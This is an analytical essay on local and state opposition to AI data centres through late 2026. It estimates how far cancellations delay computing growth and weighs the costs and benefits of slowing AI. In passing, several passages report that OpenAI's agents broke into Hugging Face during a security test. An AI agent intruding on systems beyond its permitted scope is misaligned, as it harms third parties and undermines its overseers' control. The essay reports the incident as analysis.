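By early December 2026, Congress had not limited frontier AI development, but residents and local officials had stopped dozens of data centre projects nominally worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Many would probably have failed anyway, and developers can move some of the others. By a rough estimate, the cancellations up to October 2026 will delay growth in American computing capacity by three weeks to two months. There is even less evidence that hostility has slowed the use of AI at work.

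### How many data centres have opponents stopped?

After sustained local opposition, developers cancelled two data-centre projects in 2023, six in 2024 and at least 25 in 2025, according to data from the market intelligence service Heatmap Pro reported in Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*. The 25 projects would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts (GW) of electricity, about five times the power of Colossus 2, which the research group Epoch AI ranked as the largest AI data centre running in September 2026.

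Cancellations grew quickly in 2026. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that developers had cancelled at least $260 billion of planned investment by early October, about half of it between July and September.

Two other trackers publish their own counts. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives figures from the firm Relae. Fortune (2026), Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) give figures from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs.

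| Tracker | What it counts | Period | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro | Cancelled after sustained local opposition | July–September 2026 | – | About $130 billion |
| Relae | Stopped after community pushback | July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | All of 2025 | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | January–March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
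| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

Heatmap Pro's total for the third quarter is twice Relae's, so nobody knows the true figure precisely. Data Center Watch includes delayed projects, some of which will still open. Its total fell by almost half between the first and second quarters, while Heatmap Pro's reached a record in the third. Heatmap Pro sells its data on local opposition, so it has some interest in making the problem look serious.

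A project cancelled after opposition may have had other problems too. A developer who can't find a customer or enough electricity may withdraw, and the neighbours will reasonably believe their opposition stopped the project. Of the 16 projects in Relae's count, local governments formally refused seven and stopped four more with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. Opponents' influence is clearest in the 11 projects that governments blocked.

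Opponents also seem to be winning more often. In 2025 nearly 100 projects met some form of opposition, according to Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash*, and developers cancelled about a quarter of that number. In 2026 about half of the projects that met a local backlash were cancelled. Heatmap may have defined opposition slightly differently for the two figures, but the difference between a quarter and a half is large.

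### New York's pause

On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62, the country's first statewide moratorium on large data centres. The state's environmental department must hold back certain permits for data centres that use 50 megawatts or more (DLA Piper, *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York*, 2026). This is narrower than the ban on construction for up to a year that news reports described. The pause lasts until another state agency finishes a study of the industry's effects on electricity, water, air and noise. Hochul expects this to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline (Foley, 2026).

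Local governments can still issue their own permits, and developers can go ahead if the state declared their applications complete before the order. Data centres used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt.

The order can't have stopped much construction in its first months, because New York had almost no large data centres (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*). It may matter more later, because by May 2026 there were requests to connect data centres with a combined demand of nearly 12 GW to the state's grid, more than 8 GW of which had joined the queue in 2025.

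### Texas stops and starts again

Texas was a much bigger test, because analysts expected it to overtake Virginia as the world's largest data-centre market. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told the main grid operator, ERCOT, to stop approving connections for data centres until it had audited them. Abbott had courted the industry a year earlier, but he was now up for re-election, and *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* (Webb, 2026) reports that a poll had put him only one point ahead. In September he also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data-centre projects.

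The energy research firm BloombergNEF calculated that the pause affected 49.8 GW of projects, about 20% of all the data-centre capacity planned in the United States. But it expected only about 1.2 GW to open on the Texas grid between April 2026 and March 2027, Utility Dive reports. A pause of a few months could therefore delay very few buildings, even though it affects a fifth of the country's planned capacity. ERCOT had already intended to check many of the projects. *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026) quotes its officials as saying that Abbott's order moved those checks forward and added some requirements.

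The pause was incomplete and short. In October two advocacy groups found that some construction permits had gone through the environmental agency's automated system despite the order. The agency then suspended 17 approvals and made developers apply on paper. Abbott lost the election on 3 November, and the agency was issuing permits again by 16 November (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). One of the first went to a gas-fired power plant for a $24 billion data centre that SpaceX plans to build. ERCOT had still not published its audit results.

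Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a stricter moratorium, which would last until the legislature passes protections for residents. She takes office on 19 January 2027.

Universal Asset Owners' *Texas Just Discovered It Has a Veto Over the AI Build* reports that in August the federal Energy Information Administration cut its forecast for 2027 growth in Texas electricity demand from 14% to 6%, giving this short pause as the reason. The agency may raise its forecast again now that permits have resumed. It still expected record national electricity use in both 2026 and 2027, mainly because of data centres, according to Semafor's *US power demand to hit new highs on data center buildout* (2026).

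Other states have mostly discussed pauses without imposing them. In September, at least fifteen had moratorium bills, but few if any were likely to become law soon, according to Heatmap's *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026). A county's decision can matter more than a state's. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres, voted that month to pause new applications, according to a headline in DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

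### Where do blocked projects go?

Some blocked projects come back. In Arizona, a developer called Tract withdrew a $14 billion project after local authorities blocked the rezoning it needed. In August 2024 it announced a revised version near Buckeye's airport, this time with the mayor's support. Others go ahead at the original site despite local opposition. Fortune reported that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre and that construction began a few weeks later.

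The trackers' totals don't show how many cancelled projects developers moved elsewhere, so these cases can't show how often that happens. Developers have strong reasons to look for another site, because they may already have customers or have ordered chips. They can also look abroad. The Indian state of Andhra Pradesh has approved more than 6.5 GW of AI data centres in the city of Visakhapatnam, where residents have also protested.

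Companies can also avoid some obstacles by generating their own power. New Project Media's *Texas data center pause garners industry support, but brings out behind-the-meter bulls* reports that several energy companies expected the uncertainty in Texas to increase demand for power plants on data-centre sites. But gas turbines beside a data centre bring noise and pollution, which may provoke more opposition. The article also reports that large utilities and power producers supported Abbott's audit because it would clear speculative projects out of the queue for grid connections. If they are right, a measure that Abbott took under pressure from opponents could help serious developers connect sooner.

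### How much capacity have the cancellations cost?

Heatmap compares the $260 billion of cancellations with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies will probably invest in AI and data centres in 2026. The $800 billion is one year's spending, while developers would have spent the $260 billion over several years, if they had managed to raise it at all. The loss is therefore a smaller share of investment than the roughly one-third that the comparison suggests.

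A more useful comparison is between the cancelled capacity and all the capacity developers have planned. If 49.8 GW is about 20% of American plans, the total is roughly 250 GW. Converting $260 billion into gigawatts is harder, because some announced prices include the chips and others don't. SpaceX's Texas project would cost about $32 billion per gigawatt, judging by the size of its power plant. The 1.4 GW project in Saline would cost about $11 billion per gigawatt. At those prices, $260 billion would pay for 8 to 23 GW.

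Heatmap thinks its total is too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their cost. If the other 40% are as large on average, opponents have stopped between 14 and 38 GW, or roughly 5–15% of planned American capacity.

The real loss is probably towards the lower end of that range or below it. Developers often propose the same data centre in several places before choosing one, and opponents tend to stop projects early, when many would have failed anyway. BloombergNEF was tracking about 50 GW of projects in Texas but expected only about 8 GW of new capacity to open there by 2030. Texas officials were more optimistic, and thought 65 GW of the 200 GW that might qualify for ERCOT's first round of approvals would probably exist by 2032.

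Most of the effect is also still to come. EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026) reports that most projects due to open in 2027 are already progressing, while those planned for 2028 or later are more exposed to new rules.

### What would it take to cause a six-month delay?

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Suppose that the world's total AI computing capacity grows at the same rate, and that each lost data centre takes a proportional share of computing power with it. The share of capacity that must be missing to cause a delay is then:

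L = 1 − 2^(−d/9)

Here d is the delay in months and L is the missing share of the capacity that would otherwise exist. For a delay of six months, L is 37%. A loss of 5% would cause a delay of about three weeks, and a loss of 15% a delay of about two months. These two figures are the estimated range of the delay caused by the American cancellations so far, if none of the projects moves elsewhere.

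Opponents can't remove data centres that are already running, so they would have to block an even larger share of new ones. If today's capacity is 100 units, it would reach 635 in two years at the current growth rate, and a six-month delay would leave it at 400. Opponents would need to block 235 of the 535 units due to be added, or 44%. To cause the same delay within one year, they would need to block 61% of that year's additions.

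Opposition would also have to succeed in the right places. If two-thirds of the new capacity were due to open in the United States, American opponents acting alone would have to stop about 66% of the American share over the two years. If developers found new sites for a third of the projects they lost, opponents would have to block nearly all the American capacity. Town councils acting separately almost certainly could not do that, but a national moratorium could, and some leading House Democrats called for one in November 2026.

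How long opposition delays AI depends heavily on how fast capacity is growing. If the doubling time lengthened to 18 months, losing 21% of capacity would cause a six-month delay. Opposition will therefore matter more if growth slows for other reasons.

### Shortages of power and chips

The calculation assumes that losing a site means losing computing power, which is true only when companies have nowhere else to put their chips. If chips are scarcer than buildings, a company that loses one site can send the chips to another, and the delay may be close to zero.

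Slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment also limit the growth of data centres, according to the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook, published in November 2026. The agency doesn't expect companies to build every project they have planned, because plans in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what the local grids can support. It still projects that data centres worldwide will double their electricity use to about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030.

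Delays were common before the state moratoria. In February 2026 the data company Sightline Climate warned that up to half of the data-centre projects due to open worldwide that year could be late. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), up to 11 GW of the capacity due that year showed no signs of construction, even though a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. Axios attributes the delays to shortages of power and grid equipment as well as local opposition.

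Opposition can't explain the main slowdown in the growth of chip sales either. Epoch AI found that the computing power of chips sold was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. Heatmap Pro counted only six cancelled data centres in 2024, when growth slowed.

AI systems have meanwhile improved faster than before. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, had been rising by about 14 points a year. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, or about four months' progress at that rate. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that month that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

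These results suggest that computing capacity is an incomplete measure of the pace of frontier development, because better research methods can produce stronger models from the same number of chips. But AI systems that do research also need computers to run on, so a large enough shortage would eventually slow them too. The results also don't rule out an effect from opposition, since few of the data centres cancelled in 2026 would have been open yet.

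### How companies have responded

AI companies and their investors have noticed the hostility. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* reports on a warning in SpaceX's prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling shares. SpaceX warns that if people come to see AI as very disruptive, this could lead to government restrictions, "societal concerns or unrest", or both, any of which could harm its business. This is weak evidence that SpaceX expects trouble, because companies list many unlikely risks in prospectuses to avoid being sued for leaving out an important one.

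In notes to clients, Morgan Stanley analysts called public pushback an emerging "binding constraint" on data centres, as Axios reported, and Jefferies thought setbacks were reducing investors' confidence. Investors still kept putting money in.

Hostility has had a clearer effect on the terms companies offer. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity that its data centres would not raise other customers' bills, and to stop asking for local property-tax breaks. Promises like these raise a project's cost, but they may make the project easier to build, because higher bills are one of the main reasons people object.

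People at the leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, have also begun talking about slowing down. In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their strongest internal models were safe to release. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Neither company promised to stop training more powerful models.

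Protest organisers have claimed some credit for this change. The main evidence for this is that the companies now talk about something protesters had demanded. But many of the companies' own researchers wanted it too, and events inside the companies are a more direct explanation. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI called this a "warning shot". Public hostility may have made it easier for employees to speak up, as the idea of a cultural permission structure suggests, but showing that protests changed a decision would require testimony or internal documents.

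### Have workers and customers refused to use AI?

Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 16% used it every day. A smaller share of businesses used it. Fortune reported in December, citing Census Bureau figures, that a quarter of American businesses used AI, though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms did. The employee and business figures are not directly comparable, because an employee can use a chatbot their employer never bought, and large firms employ more people than small ones.

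Most businesses don't use AI, but hostility is only one possible reason. Many may not have found a profitable use for it. In a McKinsey survey published in August 2026, 37% of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit, no more than in the previous survey. Adoption is still rising gradually, and hostility may be slowing it, but these surveys can't show by how much.

Customers' spending also gives little sign of a boycott. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Its annualised revenue then stayed at about $50 billion for two months, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. Competition could explain that pause as easily as customers refusing to use AI.

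Luis von Ahn, who runs the language-learning company Duolingo, is one of the few chief executives who have linked a backlash to lost growth. In April 2025 he announced that the company would be "AI-first" and would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do. Angry users said they were deleting the app. Daily users still grew by about 40% over the year to the second quarter, but this was at the bottom of the range the company had forecast, and von Ahn partly blamed his own remarks about AI.

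AI-generated music gets few plays on the streaming service Deezer, at least as much because of the company's choices as because of listeners' own. Deezer said in October 2026 that it received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, but that they made up only 1–3% of streams. The company labels the tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, so few listeners come across them.

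Workers have had more success when they could stop work together. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Their contract lets writers use AI if the studio agrees, but studios can't require it. Workers at Samsung in South Korea who threatened to strike in 2026 didn't object to making AI chips, but wanted a larger share of the profits from them. Samsung's share price rose when they reached a deal.

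## What could a backlash cost, and could it hit the wrong target?

Opponents have stopped some data centres, but this will probably delay growth in American computing capacity by two months at most. A longer delay could lead to many deaths if AI would otherwise have produced new treatments sooner, but it could also save lives by giving people time to prevent a catastrophe. A backlash that held up useful applications of AI and left frontier development alone would deprive people of the benefits without making them any safer.

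### Lives lost while waiting

In 2023 the journalist Kelsey Piper made the case against slowing AI down, although she favored slowing it. She was responding to a man who had asked supporters of a moratorium to think about people with terminal illnesses, who can't wait. About 150,000 people die every day, and Piper thought sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent nearly all of these deaths. Only tens of thousands of top researchers work on biomedical problems. If AI systems became better at this work than people, companies could run hundreds of millions of them at once, and a cure for cancer that people might have found in 2200 could arrive within years.

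Piper's grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought advanced AI might be their best chance of living more than a few years longer. She still wanted a slowdown, because nobody could recover from the worst catastrophes.

More researchers might not speed up medicine as much as Piper hoped. Scientists designed the first Covid-19 vaccines within days, but testing and manufacturing them took most of a year. A drug against ageing would need much longer trials. And many poor people die of diseases that doctors already know how to cure.

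A slowdown in frontier development need not delay all medical AI, since hospitals can use smaller, specialised systems like the one in the Swedish breast-screening trial. But some specialised systems could be dangerous too. A system that could design vaccines might also help somebody start a pandemic.

### How much safety would justify a delay?

A simple calculation shows how these costs and benefits compare. Let L be the number of lives a treatment would save each year, D the length of the delay in years, and N the number of people a catastrophe would kill. The delay saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by more than p:

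p = (L × D) / N

Suppose a treatment designed with AI would save 1 million lives a year, and opposition delays it by two years, so 2 million people die who would have been saved. If the catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive, the delay would save as many lives on average as it loses if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.024 percentage points, or about 1 in 4,100. The table shows how this threshold changes with other made-up numbers.

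| Lives saved per year | Delay | Lives lost in the catastrophe | Break-even fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2 years | 8.2 billion (everyone alive) | 1 in 4,100 |
| 1 million | 2 years | 80 million | 1 in 40 |
| 62 million (roughly everyone who dies) | 2 years | 8.2 billion | 1 in 66 |
| 1 million | 2 years | 108.2 billion (including 100 billion future people) | 1 in 54,000 |

Counting future generations makes a delay much easier to justify. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used this reasoning to conclude that a delay of more than 10 million years could be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who later co-founded a company that aims to automate work, objects that this conclusion rests on several doubtful assumptions. One is that it would be no loss if everyone alive died painlessly and other people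 replaced them. Another is that a civilisation delayed by a million years would be as valuable as one that began soon.

But even if only people now alive count, a small reduction in risk can justify a delay. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that a two-year delay would remove a fifth of that risk, should accept the delay even if AI could prevent every death in the world. So the main disagreement is about whether a delay would lower the risk at all. If it wouldn't, the 2 million people would die with no reduction in risk. Deaths would also bring no added safety if opponents delayed something that was never going to cause a catastrophe, such as software that reads breast scans.

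### Bostrom's argument for speed

Bostrom has since studied the question from the point of view of people alive today. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a safe superintelligence would find treatments that raised this to 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone instead, building it immediately increases life expectancy when:

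(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. That threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

The 97% applies only to a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. Bostrom's next model allows for waiting while researchers make it safer. The best delay, in years, is:

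t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of extinction at the start, m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), and m₁ is the death rate after a success (1/1,400). The rate of safety progress is r, which equals −ln(1 − g) if the risk falls by a fraction g each year. When the formula gives a negative number, people gain nothing by waiting. It gives these results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if it starts at 50% |
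|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Delay isn't worthwhile when safety research is very slow, because too many people die during the wait, and a short delay is enough when the research is very fast. These results give a rough estimate of how well people must use the extra time for a delay to be worthwhile.

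Bostrom also thinks the best time to pause is late, once researchers have a very capable system they can test directly. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which is nearly the reverse of the argument for opposing AI early. He adds that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than the young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

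The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's paper accelerationist and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A more specific problem is that superintelligence might not be the only way to slow ageing. Bostrom concedes that if people became confident that an effective treatment would arrive within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a treatment is. He also leaves future generations out of this analysis, though he has said he wouldn't defend that approach as the whole of ethics.

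### Useful applications and hidden systems

Opposition is most likely to affect the kinds of AI that people can see. Reason's *The Coming Techlash Could Kill AI Innovation Before It Helps Anyone* warns that hostility could keep AI out of hospitals, schools and traffic systems, which depend on patients, parents and drivers cooperating. The article gives no example of a medical system that hostility has blocked, but notes that some school districts banned AI tools and later reversed the bans. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 and lifted the ban that May.

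The strongest models at OpenAI and Anthropic are internal, so the public can't refuse to use them and can't easily oppose the ones it doesn't know exist. If hostility made companies reluctant to release new models, the companies could still use those models to build the next ones. There is no good evidence that hostility has had this effect so far, since companies seem to hold models back mainly for safety reasons.

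Data-centre opponents do affect frontier AI development, but companies use the same data centres to serve customers, including hospitals and scientists. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Cy McNeill of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, who says a national moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services". The coalition's members would lose money from a moratorium, but the warning is reasonable. A moratorium wouldn't stop a company that ran short of computers from raising prices or limiting customers' use while it went on training its next model.

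Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* that fights over data centres may even suit AI companies, which can withstand losing many sites and would rather argue about buildings than about whether AI should replace teachers and doctors. They also think that well-funded developers can often overcome local opposition. A data centre for OpenAI and Oracle in Saline, Michigan, went ahead despite a local vote because the developers sued the township of about 3,000 people and obtained a settlement.

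Schneier and Sanders have no direct evidence that the companies prefer these fights. Microsoft's promise to pay more for electricity suggests that it finds them expensive.

### Other ways a backlash could backfire

Some work could move to places with weaker rules. Bostrom warns that a pause could drive AI research underground or towards less scrupulous developers, and that an exemption for national security would move it from civilian companies to the military. The bans on ribbon looms similarly shifted trade to Basel. For AI, the best evidence concerns power plants rather than research. xAI relied heavily on gas turbines at its Colossus 1 data centre, and other developers who can't get a grid connection quickly have followed its example. A rule that delays connections could therefore leave residents with more pollution. There is little sign that American companies have moved frontier training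 abroad to escape public hostility.

AI could also become a partisan issue, which would make it harder to pass laws that need votes from both parties. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new data centres, but Fortune (2026) reports that most lawmakers in both parties rejected it. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) found potential Democratic presidential candidates competing to oppose data centres while avoiding Sanders's call to halt AI. Representative Ro Khanna, for example, wanted a pause on construction in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin.

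Local opposition is much less partisan. *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (Jacobin, 2026) describes protests by suburban homeowners in Missouri, families in Georgia and conservative farmers in Michigan. Jacobin, a socialist magazine, hopes these people will form a working-class coalition, but the November ballot measures support its claim that data-centre opponents come from both parties. National politicians could still divide these opponents. If Democrats make a moratorium their main AI policy, Republicans who dislike data centres may hesitate to support it.

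A hostile public may also reward companies for promises that change very little. In March 2026, government officials who had acknowledged public doubts about data centres brought technology executives to Washington to pledge that their companies would pay for the electricity the centres use. Sanders replied that voters needed more than voluntary assurances. The pledge could keep household bills down, but it would not make frontier systems safer.

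In September the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, made a promise more relevant to safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed slowing the rate at which AI systems improve and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The company has since begun working with the evaluators, so the promise wasn't empty. But Amodei attributed the promise to faster progress in AI and the Hugging Face break-in, so it is weak evidence about how companies respond to public hostility.

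A backlash can also provoke people who like AI. A reader who replied to *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful* thought that most members of an online forum for speeding up AI had joined out of annoyance at ill-informed attacks on AI art. That forum had about 13,000 members, while a more general one on the same site had 3.7 million, so the effect was probably small. The AI industry's campaign spending is a much larger reaction, though the industry was responding more to attempts to regulate AI than to general hostility.

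Violence could do more damage. Activists threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam, and vandals attacked Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that AI safety groups condemned an attack on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, while some other opponents of AI celebrated it. It argues that a broad political movement could have given angry people something better to do. Nobody has shown that these attacks changed public opinion of AI, but they could make it easier for companies to dismiss peaceful critics.

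### Should AI's opponents support each other's arguments?

Jeff Kaufman, a programmer who left his job to work on preventing pandemics, wants AI development to slow down but thinks many popular objections to AI are wrong. He believes people greatly exaggerate AI's use of energy and water, and compare typical work by AI with the best work by humans. He also expects AI to lead to more art rather than less. He takes other common worries seriously, including unemployment, scams and cheating at school.

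Kaufman is unsure what to do about this. Political movements usually need supporters with different values, and people who worry about water want the same slowdown he does. But he thinks automatic opposition to new things has done great harm to housing, nuclear power and GM crops, and he doesn't want to encourage it. For now he still objects to arguments that seem wrong, but tries to put more emphasis on where he agrees.

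The opposite view is that almost any friction helps. *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful* advises people who fear a catastrophe not to worry too much about "wrong" concerns, such as the environment or artists' rights. It also warns against repeating every anti-AI story and admits that hostility could push companies to make empty claims about safety or to work in secret.

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter in his newsletter, the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he strongly disagrees with them. But he objects to organisations that survey the public to find whichever message turns people against AI. If people learn that campaigners chose an argument because it tested well, they may stop trusting those campaigners on other subjects too.

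An alliance based on a bad argument is also easy to break. If a town opposes a data centre because of its water use, the developer can install a cooling system that recycles the water. The town then has what it wanted, and the company can still train the same model. People who fear that model have lost an ally and are no safer. The same can happen when an objection is sound, as with electricity bills, but people are less likely to feel misled afterwards.

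AI's opponents may not be able to work together anyway. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* points out that some of them fear extinction while others think this fear is part of the industry's marketing. The writer Anton Leicht thinks a mass movement for AI safety would be "captured by reductive overtones" and promote misguided proposals, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. His warning is most convincing for demands that need technical detail. But unions, parents and safety researchers could agree on independent testing without agreeing about why they want it.

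### Does panic about AI help the companies?

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* that critics who oppose AI as a whole may be helping the companies they dislike. They point out that "AI" covers very different things, from small programs that find patterns in medical data to chatbots that need huge data centres. When protesters treat all of these as one powerful and almost independent being, they repeat the industry's exaggerated description of its products.

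Luccioni and LaCroix compare this with the sociologist Stanley Cohen's account of a moral panic, in which journalists exaggerate a small incident, public figures condemn some unpopular group, and the authorities bring in harsh measures that outlast the panic. Luccioni and LaCroix think the AI panic is unusual because the alarm comes largely from the people who make and sell the technology. A company that calls its product dangerous enough to destroy civilisation also makes it sound powerful, which may attract investors. Luccioni and LaCroix also think the alarm distracts people from pollution, the copying of artists' work and bad working conditions.

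After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, much of the discussion was about the agents' strange behaviour. Luccioni and LaCroix make a good point about responsibility when they argue that people should have treated the incident as an ordinary failure of corporate security. Treating AI as one thing also lets companies take credit for what unrelated systems do. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has told people who want a sustainable future to "lean into AI", but most of the AI that helps climate scientists is far smaller than the language models behind the demand for new data centres.

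The argument about companies' motives is weaker. A warning may be true even if a company profits from it, and many people who fear a catastrophe, such as the 42 mathematicians who wrote to the Royal Society's president, have no AI product to sell. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed California's first bill on catastrophic risks, which is hard to explain if they wanted the public to fear catastrophes so that governments would regulate them. Schneier and Sanders answer a version of this objection by suggesting that rival companies back different safety policies but all benefit from seeming powerful. That could be true, but almost anything a company did would be consistent with it.

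Some evidence also contradicts the claim that fear of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. In experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed some participants headlines about AI's catastrophic risks. These participants became more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments tested individuals' opinions, and politicians with limited time might still neglect one danger for the other.

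### Could a pause become permanent?

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that laws with no fixed end date will delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Some moratoria end quickly, like the 1974 halt to recombinant DNA experiments, but others become permanent. Three countries stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, and a treaty banned most kinds of test in 1963. Germany's government announced a three-month nuclear moratorium after Fukushima and later closed every reactor.

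Barnett thinks a pause in AI would tend to continue because nobody knows how to prove an advanced system is safe. If chips and methods kept improving during the pause, companies could also build much stronger systems as soon as it ended, which would make governments more nervous about ending it. People who wanted to protect their jobs might campaign to extend it. Bostrom adds that each generation of leaders might put off the decision, like a swimmer who keeps delaying getting into cold water.

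The wording of a law can make this more likely. Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop construction until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. It doesn't set an end date, so the moratorium would continue if Congress couldn't agree on that law.

Barnett also argues that a very long pause would need something like a worldwide police state. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945, so if an international ban made computers ten times as expensive, they would return to their old price within about a decade. As computers became cheaper, governments would have to watch more and more people. They would also have to stop any country from breaking the agreement to get rich, and they can't stop small countries from becoming tax havens.

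This argument partly undermines Barnett's own estimate. If a pause is so hard to maintain, it is unlikely to last by accident. Critics similarly replied that countries would sooner end a pause than accept constant surveillance. Most of the lasting bans he mentions also covered things with little commercial value, such as nuclear tests and human cloning. AI is more like the Texas data centres, where the state ended its pause within months. A pause could still last too long, but a law could reduce that danger by setting an end date or listing the tests a system must pass.

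### Aiming opposition through the law

A law can target only the systems people think are dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that halting AI is infeasible and undesirable, but proposes that frontier companies be required to assess risks, allow outside tests and limit AI systems' ability to improve themselves. Such rules should have little effect on hospitals that use AI to read scans. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Amodei's company, Anthropic, might gain from rules that its competitors found harder to follow, so legislators have reason to seek advice from outside the industry as well.

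Luccioni and LaCroix also want narrower laws, though they worry about different harms. They praise a British law against AI models that generate images of child sexual abuse and a Colorado law on discrimination by hiring software. Schneier and Sanders suggest taxing AI computation so that the public gets some of the profit. All of these measures need legislators to turn a general dislike of AI into a specific rule, and angry voters may not notice whether the rule is a good one.

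Companies that ignore the public can delay AI's benefits too. Patients have to trust a medical system before it can help them, as Reason's article points out. Britain's whooping cough scare showed that trust can take many years to recover. Suppose an extra year of testing would delay a medical AI system by a year but prevent a 20% chance of a scandal that would keep it out of hospitals for ten years. The testing would prevent an average of two years of delay and add one, so patients would get the benefits sooner on average. If the chance of a scandal were below 10%, the extra year would add more delay than it prevented.
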